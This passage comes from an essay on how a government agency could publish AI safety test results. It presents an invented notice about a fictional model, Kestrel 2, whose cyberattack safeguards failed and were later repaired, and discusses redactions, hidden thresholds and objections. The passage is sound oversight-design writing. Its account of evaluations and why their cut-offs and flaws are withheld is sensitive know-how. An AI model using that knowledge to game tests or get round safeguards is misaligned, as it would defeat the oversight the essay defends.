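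Who can edit a report probably matters more than its length. A 100-page report that the company can edit can leave readers worse informed than a two-page summary that it can't. Findings from government tests are harder to protect from interference, because officials can classify those they dislike. Classification rules already forbid this when the purpose is to avoid embarrassment, but someone outside the agency has to be able to notice violations.

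### An invented notice

A government agency could combine these tools in a one-page notice. In this invented example, the agency found a problem in March with Kestrel 2, a model made by the company Harrow Systems. Harrow fixed the problem, and the agency published the notice on 21 May, the day the model came out.

| Heading | Text of the notice | Withheld, with the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test | We tested Kestrel 2 for cyberattack abilities from 1 to 19 March. This is our 17th evaluation this year, and we have published a notice for each one. | Nothing |
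| Model | We tested the version that Harrow planned to release on 2 April, and a copy without safeguards. Harrow is releasing a repaired version today. | Nothing |
| Testers and access | Six of our staff and two outside specialists had 15 working days. They could question both versions freely but could not examine their internal workings. | Testers' names, to protect them from pressure |
| Criteria | Can the model break into a simulated company network without expert help? Do its safeguards prevent this? | Nothing |
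| Threshold | A model crosses the threshold if it can do the work of a skilled professional. Its maker should then release it only if the safeguards hold. | The numerical cut-off, because a developer could aim just below it. We published a commitment to it on 22 February. |
| Tasks | There were 40 tasks. In one, the model had to find a password that an employee had left in an old file. | The other 39 tasks, which could guide attackers and spoil the test |
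| Result | Without safeguards, the model reached band 3 of 4, "skilled professional". The safeguards failed in March and held in a five-day retest in May. | Exact scores, which could reveal the cut-off, and the flaw in the safeguards, which other models may share |
| Decision | Harrow delayed the release by seven weeks at our request. We do not object to the release of the repaired version. | Nothing |
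| Dissent | Two of the eight testers thought the retest was too short and would have waited another month. | Nothing |
| Redactions | We have withheld five items. An outside reviewer who read the full report thinks they do not change the conclusion, but that the full report supports the two dissenters more strongly than this notice can show. | Nothing |
| Review | On 21 November we will replace the cut-off and publish the scores and the flaw, or sign a public explanation for any further delay. The legislature's oversight committee has the full report. | Nothing |

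A security researcher who had never seen the full report could still argue with this decision. Five days seems short for a retest when the first test took 15, and two of the people who did the work agreed. A journalist could ask Harrow whether it had changed more than the safeguards, and check in November whether the agency had kept its promise.

Exact scores are omitted because they could reveal the cut-off, even without the tasks. If the agency published scores for 17 models and listed which had crossed the threshold, a developer could tell that the cut-off lies between the highest score below it and the lowest score above it. The old scores will be safe to publish once the cut-off is replaced in November. The flaw in the safeguards is also withheld because other companies need time to check their own models, even though Harrow has repaired it.

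If Harrow had abandoned Kestrel 2, there would have been no release day and perhaps no notice, so the agency would need a deadline that didn't depend on the company, such as 90 days after the test. It could withhold an abandoned model's name if the name was a trade secret, but it should still count the test and publish the result.

Nobody has tested such a notice on readers. The vaccine experiments suggest that its bad news might make people warier of Kestrel 2 and more likely to believe the agency. The notice could also frighten people who would otherwise never have thought about AI and cyberattacks.

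### Objections to the notice

Even broad result bands might guide attackers. Suppose five powerful models are on the market, only one has weak safeguards, and an attacker needs a week to test each. Finding the weak one would take three weeks on average, and a published ranking would cut that to one. This is a good argument against ranking the safeguards of models that are already on sale. It is weaker against the Kestrel notice, because the agency reported the failure after the repair, and band 3 describes a copy without safeguards, which the public can't use.

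The objection is strongest when a company releases a model even though its safeguards failed. A notice would alert both customers and attackers. If the agency stayed silent, attackers who knew it normally published a notice could guess why. The agency could give the company a short, fixed time to make repairs and then publish. If the model is open-weight and already public, repairs may not help, and the agency might have to report only results averaged across several models, as Maple and colleagues did.

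Notices could also turn into routine reassurance. After 40 notices in which every model passed, few people would read the next one, and companies would quote it in advertisements. Navaie warns that any set of rules can become a ritual, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. The format offers some protection because officials have to fill in the line for dissent even when they would prefer not to, but they could write "none" every time.

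Outside reviewers can break the routine if they are willing to criticise, as in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Navaie also suggests independently checking some studies chosen by lottery, so that researchers can't know which of their claims will be examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. The agency could withdraw the Kestrel notice if Harrow gave the model new tools, so that the company couldn't keep advertising an old result.

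A yearly count of test results would also help. If the agency reported that 9 of its 40 tests had crossed a threshold and 6 had led to a delay, readers would know that it sometimes finds problems. If it found none for three years, they could reasonably ask whether the tests were too easy, as investors did after the European stress tests of 2010.

These measures are unlikely to persuade committed sceptics. Someone who is sure that the agency works for the AI companies can dismiss the reviewer as an accomplice and the dissent as staged. A cryptographic commitment won't reassure someone who thinks the original document was a lie.

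But the notice is mainly for people who haven't made up their minds, and the Flight 800 experiments found no sign that only conspiracy-minded readers react to redactions. A committed sceptic may also be right that the agency is protecting Harrow, in which case the notice would give the agency's critics two dissenters to look for, a hash to check and a date on which to demand the scores.
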